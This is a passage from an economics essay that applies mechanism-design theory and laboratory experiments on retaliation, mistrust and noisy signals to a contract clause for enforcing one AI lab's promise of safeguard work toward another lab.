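| $10 billion | $1.5 billion | 15% |
| $100 billion | $4.9 billion | 5% |
| $1 trillion | $15.5 billion | 1.5% |

A board would have to risk billions of dollars to enforce a promise that costs $8 million to keep. Losing even the smallest of these amounts could ruin a company with little cash, and a lab that cannot pay g has less to fear from losing.

The table may also overstate how much large companies dislike risk. Shareholders who own many companies have little reason to want any one of them to avoid a fair gamble. An investor with equal stakes in both labs would not be affected, because Lab B would win whatever Lab A lost. Executives may be more cautious, since a loss of several billion dollars could end their careers. But if Lab A is indifferent to risk, no random fine with an average of zero can deter it.

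The gamble must also suit Lab B. Suppose both labs are worth $10 billion and dislike risk equally. The gamble of 1,094 either way would hurt Lab B as much as losing 60, so an innocent Lab B would pay 10 in cash to avoid it. The drafters could compensate Lab B by tilting the gamble, so that Lab A pays 804 if it loses the toss and receives 744 if it wins. This is still as bad for Lab A as losing 60, and its value to Lab B is almost exactly zero. But if the drafters have misjudged Lab B and it is actually indifferent to risk, it would value the toss at its average gain of 30. After a breach, it would sign the indemnity to get that gamble. The drafters therefore need to know fairly accurately how each lab feels about risk, and the labs may have reason to misrepresent this.

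Finally, Lab A might buy insurance. An insurer should charge very little to take over Lab A's winnings and losses on a fair coin toss, and Lab A could then challenge an innocent Lab B and keep nearly all of the 30. Hart raised this possibility too, and Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could keep the details of the randomising device, such as its computer program, to themselves. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion to register the contract publicly, since the insurer could learn the odds from a registered clause. A secret device would also give the labs something else to argue about. Banning insurance would be simpler, but the ban would be as vulnerable to middlemen as the ban on side contracts.

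### How much depends on timing

Several of these solutions work by leaving the parties no time to bargain. *Contract, Mechanism Design, and Technological Detail* (Watson 2005) shows that what a contract achieves can depend on when renegotiation happens and on who carries out the final act.

In his example, a masonry supplier hires an agency to prepare an advertisement for a trade show. If someone has put in enough effort beforehand, using the advertisement is worth 5 to the supplier and 3 to the agency. Otherwise, it is worth nothing to either. The supplier decides whether to use it, and cannot change its mind once the show begins. The table covers the case where the agency has to make the effort. It shows the largest reward a contract can give the agency for doing so, including the agency's own benefit of 3.

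| When the parties can renegotiate | How the contract works | Largest reward for effort |
|---|---|---|
| Only before they send messages | The messages determine whether the supplier must use the advertisement | 8 |
| Also after they send messages | The messages determine whether the supplier must use the advertisement | 4 |
| Also after they send messages | The supplier's own decision to use it determines the price | 8 |

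The last contract needs no messages. The supplier pays almost 5 extra if it uses the advertisement, so it uses the advertisement if it is good and leaves it out if it is worthless. By the time a court sees what the supplier did, the show has begun, so the parties have nothing left to bargain over. However, the improvement is only partial. If the supplier has to make the effort and the parties can renegotiate after sending messages, a contract can give the supplier at most 5 of the 8.

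*On Watson's Non-Forcing Contracts and Renegotiation* (Serrano, 2004) disputes the result and argues that contracts of this kind exceed Maskin and Moore's limits only by admitting undesirable equilibria. Watson answers that in his example nearly all such contracts have a unique equilibrium outcome. He thinks another of Serrano's objections assumes that the parties can choose who takes the final action. Watson's assumption that they can't seems closer to the truth for the labs, because only Lab B can release its own model.

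The drafters could therefore treat an irreversible act by Lab B as its answer. For example, publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could count as signing the indemnity, since nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Releasing a model that runs on Lab B's own servers would be less suitable, because Lab B could withdraw it and release it again while the labs bargained. Watson's approach would not protect fines owed to an outsider, because in his model the parties have a last chance to renegotiate just before any payment and always use it to keep such fines for themselves.

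### Giving the labs less to bargain over

The labs can also reduce their dependence on the fines. If the outsider holds the indemnity, and the labs cannot cancel it but can still split the fines, the drafters could raise the indemnity to 500, so that it costs Lab B an average of 50 after a breach and 5 otherwise. They could then set the cash option at 20 and lower the fines to 15 for Lab B and 25 for Lab A. After a failed challenge, the labs would split the combined 40.

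| After a challenge, with the fines split | Lab B | Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| Lab B kept its promise and signs | 0 | −5 |
| Lab B broke its promise and signs | −45 | −5 |
| Lab B pays cash | −35 | +15 |

Lab B signs if it is innocent and pays cash if it is guilty, so Lab A makes only valid challenges. Admitting a breach still costs Lab B 15, less than the 35 it would lose by lying. The clause works for any division that gives Lab B between three-eighths and three-quarters of the 40. Unlike in the original clause, the fines are small compared with the indemnity. The drawback is that a bank or insurer must guarantee a much larger promise.

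The labs could drop the message game. If Lab B had to sign the original indemnity of 200 whenever it deployed a model, doing the safeguard work would reduce its expected payment from 20 to 2. That saves 18 for work that costs 8, so Lab B would do it without any statement or challenge, and the labs would have no fines to renegotiate. An honest lab would still pay an average of 2 per model, and 200 if an incident happened anyway. The message game spares honest labs this risk, but the standing indemnity is probably safer for breaches that make a definable incident more likely, unless the labs can find an arbitrator and an outsider they trust.

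## Testing the clause on people: retaliation and mistrust in the laboratory

The clause for the two labs relies on Lab B paying the cash after a valid challenge instead of signing the indemnity, and on Lab A being confident enough of this to risk a fine. Economists have tested similar assumptions by paying volunteers to play the standard mechanism as buyers and sellers. The mechanism often failed. Some players lied because they did not trust the other side to act sensibly, and others gave up money to punish a challenge they had deserved.

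### A good worth 70 or 20

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, recruited 348 undergraduates at the University of Melbourne. Half played as buyers and half as sellers for 20 rounds, with a new partner each round. In every round the buyer received a container worth either 70 or 20 points, with equal probability. Ten points were worth one Australian dollar, and participants earned $51.10 on average.

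Each player learned about the value by seeing one coloured ball drawn from the container. In half the rounds, the valuable container held only red balls and the cheap one only blue balls, so both players knew the value for certain.

The buyer then stated a value of 70 or 20. If the seller did not challenge the statement, the buyer paid half the stated value. If the seller challenged it, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and could then buy the good for 5 more than the stated value. If the buyer accepted, the seller received both that price and the fine. If the buyer refused, there was no trade and the seller also paid a fine of 25. The table shows the payoffs when the good was worth 70.

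| Buyer states | What happens next | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | No challenge | 35 | 35 |
| 70 | Challenge, buyer refuses to pay 75 | −25 | −25 |
| 20 | No challenge | 60 | 10 |
| 20 | Challenge, buyer pays 25 | 20 | 50 |
| 20 | Challenge, buyer refuses to pay 25 | −25 | −25 |

A buyer who has lied does better by accepting the offer, so the seller gains 40 by challenging the lie. The buyer should therefore tell the truth and keep 35.

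Most of this happened. When both players knew the value, sellers challenged 93.4% of lies and only 4.1% of truthful statements of 70. Buyers accepted more than 90% of the offers that followed a lie and refused every offer that followed a truthful statement. But buyers with a valuable good lied 30.8% of the time. The rate fell slightly with practice, then stayed at roughly 25% over the last four rounds. About 38% of buyers never lied, and 11% lied in every round.

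Given how often sellers actually made challenges, a buyer could expect to earn about 33 points by telling the truth and 23 by lying.

### Why buyers lied at a loss

Buyers who thought sellers were "likely" to challenge the truth were 40 percentage points more likely to lie than buyers who thought sellers would "never" do so. The gap shrinks to 19 points when the same buyer is compared over time, so part of it reflects differences between people.

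Aghion and colleagues then ran a longer version with 90 new participants, whom they paid for accurate predictions.

| Chance of a challenge when the good is worth 70 | Buyers' average prediction | What sellers did |
|---|---|---|
| After a truthful statement | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| After a lie | 58.7% | 85.0% |

A buyer with these average beliefs would expect about 17 points from telling the truth and 37 from lying. Lying also looks safer, because a liar can always get 20 by accepting the offer, whereas an honest buyer who is challenged loses 25.

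In 73% of cases where buyers told the truth, their own predictions implied that lying would have paid better. Aghion and colleagues conclude that much of the honesty came from a preference for telling the truth rather than from the fines. The size of this effect is uncertain because correct predictions would have been near 0% or 100%, where any error in measuring beliefs makes people look less certain than they are.

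Experience did little to correct the buyers' pessimism. About 27% of them lied in each of the last ten rounds and in at least 90% of rounds overall. This group accounted for almost two-thirds of all lies. Because they never stated 70, they never found out that sellers would have left a truthful statement alone.

To test whether fear caused the lies, Aghion and colleagues ran further sessions in which sellers could not challenge a statement of 70. Among participants who played the perfect-information rounds in the second half of a session, only 7.1% of statements about a valuable good were lies.

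The labs' clause already gives a guilty lab this protection. Stating "broken" is like stating 70 because it costs the speaker money, and it ends the matter at once. But an honest Lab B that did the work has to state "kept", which Lab A can challenge, so fear of a challenge could still affect whether Lab B does the work.

### A small chance of being wrong

In the remaining rounds, each container held one or two balls of the wrong colour among its 20. The buyer and the seller saw separate draws, so they could occasionally disagree about the value.

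| Chance that a ball misleads | Buyers who saw red and stated 20 | Sellers who saw red and challenged a statement of 20 | Sellers who saw blue and challenged a statement of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| 10% | 52.2% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

Lying increased far more than the sellers' behaviour justified, since sellers still challenged most lies. Buyers had become more hopeful of getting away with a lie and more afraid that sellers would challenge the truth. These lies did not become rarer with experience. Removing challenges to a statement of 70 helped less here than under perfect information, and 27% of buyers who saw red still lied in the second half of the sessions with 10% noise.

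Aghion and colleagues also ran the experiment with a 1% chance of a misleading ball, so the two players saw different colours in only about one round in fifty. Buyers still lied about as often as they had when the chance was 5%. Common knowledge therefore matters in practice as well as in the proofs. A later section considers mechanisms that might tolerate some doubt.

### Small lies and large fines

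In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) studied a mechanism that made revenge more tempting. They published a revised version of the paper as *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), with the prices and fines in an online appendix.

The seller first decided how much effort to spend on raising the good's value. Both players then knew the value, and the buyer could state any figure from 100 to 300. The price started at 70 for a stated value of 100 and rose by 0.75 for each further point. If the seller challenged the stated value, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and could buy the good for 5 more than that value. If the buyer refused, the seller paid 250 too.

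Suppose the good is worth 260 and the buyer shaves 20 off. The table leaves out the cost of the seller's effort.

| What happens | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer states 260, no challenge | 70 | 190 |
| Buyer states 240, no challenge | 85 | 175 |
| Buyer states 240, challenge, buyer pays 245 | −235 | 495 |
| Buyer states 240, challenge, buyer refuses | −250 | −250 |

A buyer who cared only about money would accept the offer and lose 235 instead of 250. The seller would then gain 320 by challenging, so the buyer would never tell the lie.

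In the 2014 version, buyers refused about 80% of counter-offers. At that rate, a seller who challenged the lie in the table would lose 101 on average, but would gain 175 by staying silent. Sellers understood this and seldom challenged small lies. Buyers understood it too, and typically understated the value by a small amount. When Fehr and colleagues let pairs abandon the mechanism, most did.

The mechanism was supposed to encourage the seller to put in effort, and it often failed at that too. When a seller did challenge, the usual result was two large fines and no trade, so many pairs would have been better off without the mechanism.

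### Why revenge is cheap after a fine

A buyer answering a challenge cannot recover the fine of 250. Refusing costs the buyer only 15, the gain from paying 245 for a good worth 260, but it costs the seller 745, the difference between receiving 495 and losing 250. The buyer therefore gives up about two cents for each dollar the seller loses.

A larger lie would make revenge more expensive. If the buyer had stated 100, the counter-offer would be 105, and the buyer would give up a gain of 155 by refusing it to cost the seller 605, or about 26 cents for each dollar the seller loses. Buyers who want a believable threat of refusal should therefore tell small lies, which is what they did.

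The seller cannot retaliate so cheaply. A seller who expects the buyer to refuse can avoid the fine by not challenging. Challenging would cost the seller 425 and the buyer 335, so the seller would pay $1.27 for each dollar the buyer lost. Few people in experiments will pay that much to hurt someone.

Fehr and colleagues put these motives into a model of negative reciprocity, the willingness to give something up to harm a person who seems unkind. Each player maximises

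own money − ψ × λ × the other player's money

Here ψ is the most the player would ever pay to destroy one dollar of the other's money. The variable λ measures how aggrieved the player feels, from 0 to 1:

λ = (contract payoff − intended payoff) / (contract payoff − worst payoff)

The contract payoff is what the player would get if the contract worked as promised. The intended payoff is what the player thinks the other side intends to leave them with. The worst payoff is the least the other side could leave them with. λ is zero if the intended payoff is at least as large as the contract payoff.

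After a valid challenge, λ is 1, so a buyer refuses the offer in the example if ψ is above 15/745. In the model, the buyer's grievance depends on what the contract promised, not on who is to blame, so even a buyer who lied can feel wronged. Fehr and colleagues justify this by citing research in which people treat a contract as the reference point for what they are owed.

They prove that for any three-stage mechanism of this kind, and any price that varies with the good's value, there is some distribution of retaliatory feelings that leads buyers to lie sometimes in every equilibrium. This holds even if buyers and sellers are equally vengeful on average. But the simplest version of the model, in which everyone knows how vengeful everyone else is, predicts fewer challenges than the main experiment found. Sellers challenged small lies about 20% of the time, which makes more sense if they were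 unsure how a particular buyer would react.

### Attempts at repair

Fehr and colleagues first tried to make honesty more attractive by lowering the price that buyers paid when sellers did not challenge them. Buyers told fewer small lies and sellers challenged more of those lies, but buyers still refused many of the counter-offers. Some buyers overstated the value because they feared being challenged if they told the truth. The mechanism produced large losses in the early rounds, then a small overall gain once players had learned the game. In the 2014 version, only 35% of pairs kept the mechanism when they could opt out.

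They also reduced the fines, which might have made them seem less hostile, but kept them large enough to deter a buyer who cared only about money. In the 2014 version, buyers still refused 65% of the counter-offers that followed small lies. Buyers who expected a challenge whatever they said could now also state the lowest possible value, pay the reduced fine and buy the good cheaply. Only 34.5% of statements were true, and 36% of pairs kept the mechanism.

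Fehr and colleagues also ran a treatment that ruled out false challenges and another that gave participants intensive training. In their published article, they still attribute the failure to retaliation against legitimate challenges.

They had more success when they used the seller's anger to counter the buyer's. In their retaliatory-seller mechanism, the buyer and the seller state the good's value at the same time. If the stated values match, they trade at the corresponding price. If not, the seller pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine and receives the usual counter-offer, but the seller pays nothing more if the buyer refuses it.

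A seller who has told the truth and met a lie is now in the buyer's earlier position, having already paid a fine and able to retaliate cheaply. With the prices and fines from the example, a seller who is certain that the buyer will refuse gives up 175 by challenging and costs the buyer 335. Retaliation therefore costs the seller 52 cents for each dollar the buyer loses, down from $1.27. The change also helps sellers who feel no anger, because a challenge now pays on average if the buyer accepts at least 35% of the time, compared with 57% under the original mechanism.

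Fehr and colleagues report that this mechanism is more robust and achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. They also prove that, for the same fines and prices, it allows an honest equilibrium under a wider range of psychological conditions than the original. But it can have additional bad equilibria in which both players state the same false value, so the drafters would bring back a little of the sealed-envelope problem.

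Another approach is to remove the opportunity for revenge. Fehr and colleagues discuss work by Bierbrauer and Netzer on contracts in which neither side's messages can change the other's payoff if the other tells the truth. Nobody can use such a contract to retaliate, but its prices cannot reward some important kinds of investment. The standing indemnity from the last section avoids retaliation by including no challenge that could provoke it.

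### Poor reasoning or justified caution

Hart believes that limited rationality explains why nobody uses message games. If so, backward induction may be too hard for people. Aghion and colleagues cite experiments by Sefton and Yavas in which mechanisms with 8 or 12 stages did worse than one with 4, even though the 4-stage mechanism had the wrong incentives. Katok, Sefton and Yavas found that people carry out only a few steps of backward induction.

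Players seem able to handle a game with three stages. In Melbourne, sellers correctly predicted which offers buyers would accept, and nearly always made the right challenges. In the experiment by Fehr and colleagues, players predicted each other's behaviour even when the standard theory did not. Buyers correctly expected sellers to tolerate small lies, and sellers correctly expected buyers to refuse the counter-offers.

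Careless mistakes cannot explain the refusals either. Buyers who chose at random when little money was at stake would also accept some offers that the theory says to refuse, and this happened far too rarely to fit that explanation. There is also some direct evidence of a taste for revenge. Two weeks before the experiment, participants completed a questionnaire on how they respond to unkind treatment. Buyers who scored high on retaliation were significantly more likely to tell small lies, presumably because they knew they would refuse a counter-offer.

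The Melbourne lies are harder to classify. Aghion and colleagues deliberately made revenge expensive. A buyer who refused a valid counter-offer lost 45 points to take 75 from the seller, or 60 cents for each dollar the seller lost, and buyers rarely refused. So retaliation explains little of the lying there. The buyers seem to have understood the game well enough but doubted that sellers did. Their doubts were exaggerated, although a few sellers did challenge buyers who had told the truth.

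The two experiments support different explanations because revenge cost different amounts in each. Anger ruined the mechanism when revenge cost two cents per dollar, but mostly disappeared at 60 cents, where mistrust remained. A designer can control the cost of revenge through the fines and the test choice, but has less control over what each side believes about the other.

### What carries over to companies

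AI developers would have lawyers to explain the clause, but the students' problem was mostly not a lack of explanation. Aghion and colleagues gave them a table of every possible payoff, tested them on it and read a summary aloud. Lawyers could help more by talking to the other side. Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that parties who design their own mechanism would discuss how to play it, which might remove the fear of irrational challenges. The experiments did not test this. Such talks could also make matters worse, for instance if Lab B's lawyers used them to warn that the lab would sign the indemnity out of principle.

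A board that answers to shareholders should be less willing than an angry student to waste money. But a company can also have a strategic reason to retaliate. If Lab B expects to sign many agreements, losing 10 once to punish Lab A might discourage later challenges. Players in Melbourne changed partners every round, so they had little use for a reputation for retaliating. Two labs that deal with each other for years would have more reason to build one.

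Companies would also have less chance to learn than the students, some of whom played 40 rounds without abandoning their false beliefs. Two developers might go through the procedure once or twice a year, and if everything went well they would never see a challenge.

Companies are at least comfortable with arbitration. Corgnet, Gächter and Hernán-González (2025), in *The contractual dispute resolution game*, note that the American Arbitration Association handled 9,538 disputes between businesses in 2020, with claims of about $18 billion. Unlike the arbitrator in a message game, these arbitrators can investigate the facts. Their laboratory experiment compared an automated arbitrator that always discovered a seller's true cost with one that discovered it 20% of the time, and trade was more efficient with the accurate one. Only the seller knew the cost, so the result does not directly apply to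 facts that both sides know, but it suggests that spending money to make safeguard work easier to verify could be better value than better-designed fines.

### Testing the labs' own figures

No experiment has put millions of dollars at stake in such a game, but the laboratory results can still be used to test the clause. Under the original clause, a guilty Lab B that signs the indemnity out of spite gives up 10 to cost Lab A 60, or about 17 cents for each dollar Lab A loses. Aghion and colleagues cite estimates, based on Fehr and colleagues' data, that people would pay between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of a seller who had made a legitimate challenge. A Lab B run by such people would generally sign, and valid challenges would fail.

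The version with smaller fines and a larger indemnity, which the last section introduced to limit renegotiation, does much better. A party that signed out of spite would bear an indemnity that costs 50 instead of paying 20 in cash, and Lab A would lose 25 instead of gaining 15. Revenge would therefore cost an extra 30 to leave Lab A 40 worse off, or 75 cents per dollar of harm.

We can test mistrust in the same way. Suppose Lab B is as pessimistic as the average buyer in the prediction experiment. It then sees a 30.4% chance that Lab A will challenge a true statement of "kept" and a 58.7% chance that Lab A will challenge a false one. The table shows what Lab B expects each course of action to cost, including 8 for the safeguard work.

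| What Lab B does | Original clause | Smaller fines, larger indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work and states "kept" | 17.7 | 14.1 |
| Skips the work and states "broken" | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Skips the work and states "kept" | 23.5 | 20.5 |

Under the original clause, this Lab B would skip the safeguards and admit it, because it would rather pay a certain 15 than do the work and risk losing another 32 to a false challenge. The arbitrator would hear the truth, but the clause would have discouraged the work it was written to secure. Under the other version, Lab B would do the work, but would only slightly prefer this to skipping it and admitting the breach. Raising the payment for an admitted breach from 15 to 18 would strengthen that preference and still leave lying as the most expensive choice.

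The smaller fines also make a challenge harder for Lab A to justify, because it would need to think Lab B at least 62.5% likely to pay the cash, compared with 50% under the original clause. The retaliatory-seller mechanism could lower this threshold. Suppose both labs file statements at the same time, and Lab A pays 15 as soon as they differ. If Lab A then challenges and Lab B pays the cash, Lab A receives a fine of 30 from Lab B. If Lab B signs, Lab A loses only the 15 it has already paid. Once the statements differ, even a small chance of success makes a challenge worthwhile, but Lab A must still expect to win more than half the time before it contradicts Lab B.

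But this would also make a false accusation cheaper. With the original indemnity and cash option, Lab A could impose a loss of 32 on an innocent Lab B for 15, half of what a false challenge costs Lab A under the original clause. A seller who is merely angry may find that a poor bargain, but a competitor might think it worth the money.

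## Allowing for a breach that is seen imperfectly

The clause assumes that a breach is common knowledge, but in practice Lab A would at best be nearly sure of one. Aghion and colleagues showed that near certainty may not be enough, because once the parties have some doubt about the facts, each learns something from the other's moves, and this can remove the incentive to tell the truth.

### When the seller believes the buyer over its own signal

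In their example, the good is worth either 14 or 10. A buyer who says "high" pays 14, and one who says "low" pays 10 unless the seller challenges. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may buy the good for 6.

Suppose the two values are equally likely, and each party privately sees a signal, "high" or "low". The buyer's signal is wrong about once in 400 times and the seller's about once in 20. When the signals differ, the buyer's is right about 98% of the time.

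Suppose also that the buyer always tells the truth. A buyer who says "low" must then have seen a low signal, so a seller who saw a high one concludes that its own signal was wrong. If the seller challenged, it would expect the buyer to refuse the offer, which would leave the seller with a loss of about 4. It therefore stays silent and receives 10. But a buyer with a high signal can foresee this, say "low" and get a good worth 14 for 10, so the buyer won't always tell the truth.

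Making the errors rarer does not help if the buyer's signal remains much more accurate than the seller's. Aghion and colleagues also prove that this game has no equilibrium in which both parties behave almost as intended. If sellers with a high signal nearly always challenged, the buyer would lose 1 by lying and nothing by being honest, so it would never lie. Sellers would then believe every statement of "low" and stop challenging.

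### A good that always sells for the low price

Suppose instead that when the signals differ, the low one is usually right. The game can then also have an equilibrium in which the buyer says "low" whatever it has seen and the seller never challenges.

Neither party departs from this. A buyer with a high signal who faces an unexpected challenge may conclude that the seller saw a low signal, and so that the good is worth only 10. Including the fine, it would then lose 5 by buying and 4 by refusing, so it refuses. A seller who expects a refusal would lose at least 2 by challenging but gain 10 by staying silent. The buyer can therefore say "low" without risk, and a good worth 14 sells for 10.

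Under common knowledge, the buyer could not reason this way. It would be certain that the good was worth 14, so it would see an unexpected challenge only as the seller's mistake and would still buy. With even slight doubt, the buyer can treat the challenge as evidence about the good, which makes a threat to refuse believable.

This outcome is a sequential equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to games with private information. Each player must choose what is best given its beliefs, and its beliefs after an unexpected move must be consistent with that move being a rare mistake. The buyer's belief meets this condition if sellers with a low signal are much more likely to challenge by mistake than sellers with a high one.

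### Why a cleverer game does not help

Aghion and colleagues then prove that this problem affects every game that has a finite number of states and moves and enforces a rule failing Maskin monotonicity. The rule in the example fails this condition because it raises the price to 14 when the good improves from 10 to 14, even though trading at 10 becomes no less attractive to either party.

The proof begins with the moves that produce the right outcome when the good is worth 10. Because the rule is not monotonic, the same moves are a Nash equilibrium when the good is worth 14. With common knowledge, this equilibrium relies on an empty threat, but Aghion and colleagues construct small errors in the parties' signals that give someone a reason to carry it out. Adding stages or raising the fines therefore cannot remove the problem for all possible errors.

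Monotonic rules are safer when the parties have a little doubt about whether there was a breach. A game with one round of moves can usually still enforce a rule that meets a slightly stronger version of monotonicity. The penalty for a breach is not monotonic, but the standing indemnity is, because it is the same whether or not Lab B did the work.

Aghion and colleagues also use their result to defend Hart's theory of the firm. They consider a seller whose investment makes a good more likely to be valuable, though only the buyer later learns its value. If trade fails, whoever owns the good can still get its lower value elsewhere. They argue that contracts can produce nearly efficient investment with this outside option but cannot do as well without it. Who owns an asset would then matter, as Hart claimed.

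The theorem proves that a bad equilibrium exists for some small errors, but not that the parties will play it or that every useful equilibrium disappears. Aghion and colleagues leave open the possibility that parties who occasionally lie still come close to the right outcome, and the labs' original clause has an equilibrium of this kind.

### What Lab A should make of an alarm

Suppose Lab B knows what it did, but Lab A sees a signal that is wrong 5% of the time. An alarm is a signal that Lab B broke its promise. Under the original clause, Lab A gains 30 from a correct challenge and loses 30 from a mistaken one, so it challenges only if a breach is more likely than not.

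If x is the share of Lab B's "kept" statements that are false, the probability of a breach after an alarm is

0.95x / (0.95x + 0.05(1 − x))

| "Kept" statements that are false | Probability of a breach after an alarm | Lab A's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | Challenge |
| 5% | 50% | Either |
| 1% | 16% | Stay silent |

In the last row, 1,000 statements would include 10 lies and 990 true statements. The lies would cause 9.5 alarms on average and the true statements 49.5, so most alarms would be false.

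If Lab B never lied, Lab A would therefore ignore its alarms, and Lab B could then skip the work, state "kept" and pay nothing. But if more than 5% of Lab B's statements were false, Lab A would challenge after every alarm. Lying would then cost Lab B an average of 38, so Lab B would stop lying.

These pressures balance when 5% of the statements are false and Lab A challenges 22% of its alarms. Lab B then expects to lose 8.35 whether it is honest or dishonest. If it is honest, 8 of that is for the work and 0.35 is for mistaken challenges. Neither lab has to choose at random, as long as the other cannot predict what it will do.

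| Chance that Lab A's signal is wrong | Promises that Lab B breaks | Alarms that Lab A challenges | Honest labs that face a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 22% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 31% | 6.3% |

Without the clause, Lab B would break every promise, so even the result in the last row is a large improvement. But people may lie more than they do in the equilibrium, since a little noise greatly increased lying in the experiment by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues.

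The breach rate also depends on what Lab A can win or lose. If e is the chance of a wrong signal, F is Lab A's fine for a failed challenge and R is its reward for a successful one, then

x / (1 − x) = e / (1 − e) × F / R

Raising Lab A's fine to 60, which makes it harder for the labs to settle a false challenge, would increase the breach rate from 5% to 9.5%. Lowering it to 10 would reduce the rate to 1.7% but make it cheaper to harass an honest competitor.

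Better signals would also help. *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*, a 2024 paper, gives conditions under which a rule becomes enforceable once people know more about each other, but it also warns that this knowledge can change their incentive to report truthfully.

### When Lab A suspects every denial

The original clause has a worse equilibrium, in which Lab B always skips the work and admits it. Lab A would treat "kept" as a lie and challenge it, even without an alarm. Lab B would lose 40 by doing the work and being challenged, but only 15 by admitting a breach, so it skips the work. Because Lab A never hears "kept", it never finds out that its suspicion is unfounded.

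This cannot happen if Lab A sees the truth, because it would not challenge a lab that it knew had done the work. If its signals are noisy, Lab A can dismiss even a reassuring one as an error. That suspicion would be reasonable. If the chance of a challenge were 30%, for example, Lab B would lose only 12 on average by lying but 17.6 by doing the work and saying so.

The drafters can remove this equilibrium by making the work worthwhile even for a lab that expects a challenge. An honest lab then pays for the work, the fine and the indemnity, and this total must be less than the payment for an admitted breach. That payment must in turn be less than the cost of lying and facing a challenge:

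8 + 2 + fine < payment for an admitted breach < fine + cash option

The fine appears on both sides and cancels out, so the cash option has to exceed 10. The original cash option was exactly 10, so no fine could have solved the problem.

| | Original clause | Revised clause |
|---|---|---|
| Lab B's fine, and Lab A's reward for a correct challenge | 30 | 10 |
| Lab A's fine for a failed challenge | 30 | 10 |
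| Cash option | 10 | 15 |
| Payment for an admitted breach | 15 | 22 |
| Cost to Lab B of doing the work and facing a challenge | 40 | 20 |
| Cost to Lab B of lying and facing a challenge | 40 | 25 |

With the revised figures, Lab B still breaks about 5% of its promises when Lab A's signal is wrong 5% of the time, but the equilibrium with constant suspicion disappears. However, a guilty lab now saves only 5 by paying cash instead of signing the indemnity, so the test would fail if the labs could renegotiate and Lab B recovered more than 5 of the fines. The revised clause therefore needs an arbitrator who pays the outsider immediately.

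### When each party knows its own preferences

Some of the errors that Aghion and colleagues consider leave people unsure of their own preferences. The seller's challenge makes their buyer change its mind about the good. Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, argue that people usually know what they want and are less certain what others want.

In their example, a firm offers a worker a low or high wage, and the worker accepts or declines. Some workers have a good alternative and would decline the low wage, while others would accept either wage. Suppose the worker is worth 100 to the firm, the wages are 50 and 80, and the two types are equally common. The firm's signal about the worker's type is wrong 5% of the time. If the signal indicates that the worker would accept the low wage, the firm expects to earn 47.5 by offering the low wage and 20 by offering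 the high one. It therefore offers the low wage, as it would if it were certain.

If the firm knows how good the worker's alternative is but the worker is slightly unsure, the worker might read a low offer as a sign that the alternative is better than it looked, and turn the offer down. The firm may then offer every worker the high wage, which is a bad equilibrium of the kind Aghion and colleagues found.

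Eccles and Wegner prove that a two-stage game in which the parties take turns is robust to small doubts about the other party, as long as each party is certain of its own preferences. The result covers many non-monotonic rules, including the one in their example. Games with more stages are often not robust. *Price & Choose*, a 2022 paper, similarly finds that a game in which one player sets prices and the other chooses still gives an efficient outcome under a different kind of disturbance.

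Lab B knows what it did, and Lab A's ranking of cash payments does not depend on what Lab B did, so the labs have this milder kind of doubt. The standard clause nevertheless has three stages. Lab B's statement cannot change what Lab A wants, but it can still discourage a correct challenge by changing how Lab A expects Lab B to answer the test.

Eccles and Wegner also consider a weaker standard, under which the game has only one equilibrium and the probability of a wrong outcome shrinks to zero as the errors do. The revised clause meets this standard in the example, because Lab B breaks its promise about as often as Lab A's signal is wrong.

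The labs could reduce the game to two stages by deleting Lab B's opening statement. Lab A would accuse Lab B or stay silent based on its own signal, before Lab B could deny anything. If accused, Lab B would go straight to the test. However, Lab B would have no chance to admit a breach that Lab A had missed.

### Stating the facts at the same time

Eccles and Wegner note that earlier work by Baliga, and by Bergin and Sen, obtained much more favourable results by letting players move simultaneously. Chen and colleagues use mechanisms that combine simultaneous reports with a second stage. They prove that, with complete information, these mechanisms can enforce any rule that assigns one outcome to each state, and that the mechanisms are robust to small doubts about the state.

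A version for the labs could use the revised figures:

1. Both labs file sealed statements. If both state "kept", nobody pays. If Lab B states "broken", it pays 22, which goes to Lab A if Lab A also stated "broken" and to an outsider otherwise.
2. If Lab B states "kept" and Lab A states "broken", Lab B pays a fine of 10 and chooses between the cash option and the indemnity. Lab A receives the fine if Lab B pays cash. If Lab B signs, Lab A pays 10 and the outsider receives both fines.

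| Cost to Lab B, apart from the work | Lab A states "kept" | Lab A states "broken" |
|---|---|---|
| Lab B did the work and states "kept" | 0 | 12 |
| Lab B skipped the work and states "kept" | 0 | 25 |
| Lab B states "broken" | 22 | 22 |

If Lab B did the work, stating "kept" costs it less whatever Lab A states. Lab A can work this out, so it also states "kept". If Lab B skipped the work, Lab A gains by stating "broken" whatever Lab B states, because it receives 22 if Lab B admits the breach and 10 if Lab B denies it. Lab B expects Lab A to state "broken", so it admits the breach, which costs it 22 instead of the 25 it would lose by denying it.

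This reasoning uses initial rationalizability, Chen and colleagues' solution concept. It assumes that players are rational and that, before play begins, each believes the others are rational, believes the others believe this too, and so on. *Informational Puts* (2024) notes that this is weaker than backward induction. Initial rationalizability does not restrict what players may believe about each other's rationality after a surprise.

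The difference matters when a guilty Lab B states "kept" under the original clause, which no rational lab would do according to the theory. Backward induction requires Lab A to keep believing that Lab B will choose sensibly in the test. Under initial rationalizability, Lab A may decide that Lab B is irrational and might sign the indemnity, so Lab A may not challenge. Lying can then be a reasonable gamble for Lab B. With sealed statements, Lab A has to commit itself before it can see a surprising statement from Lab B.

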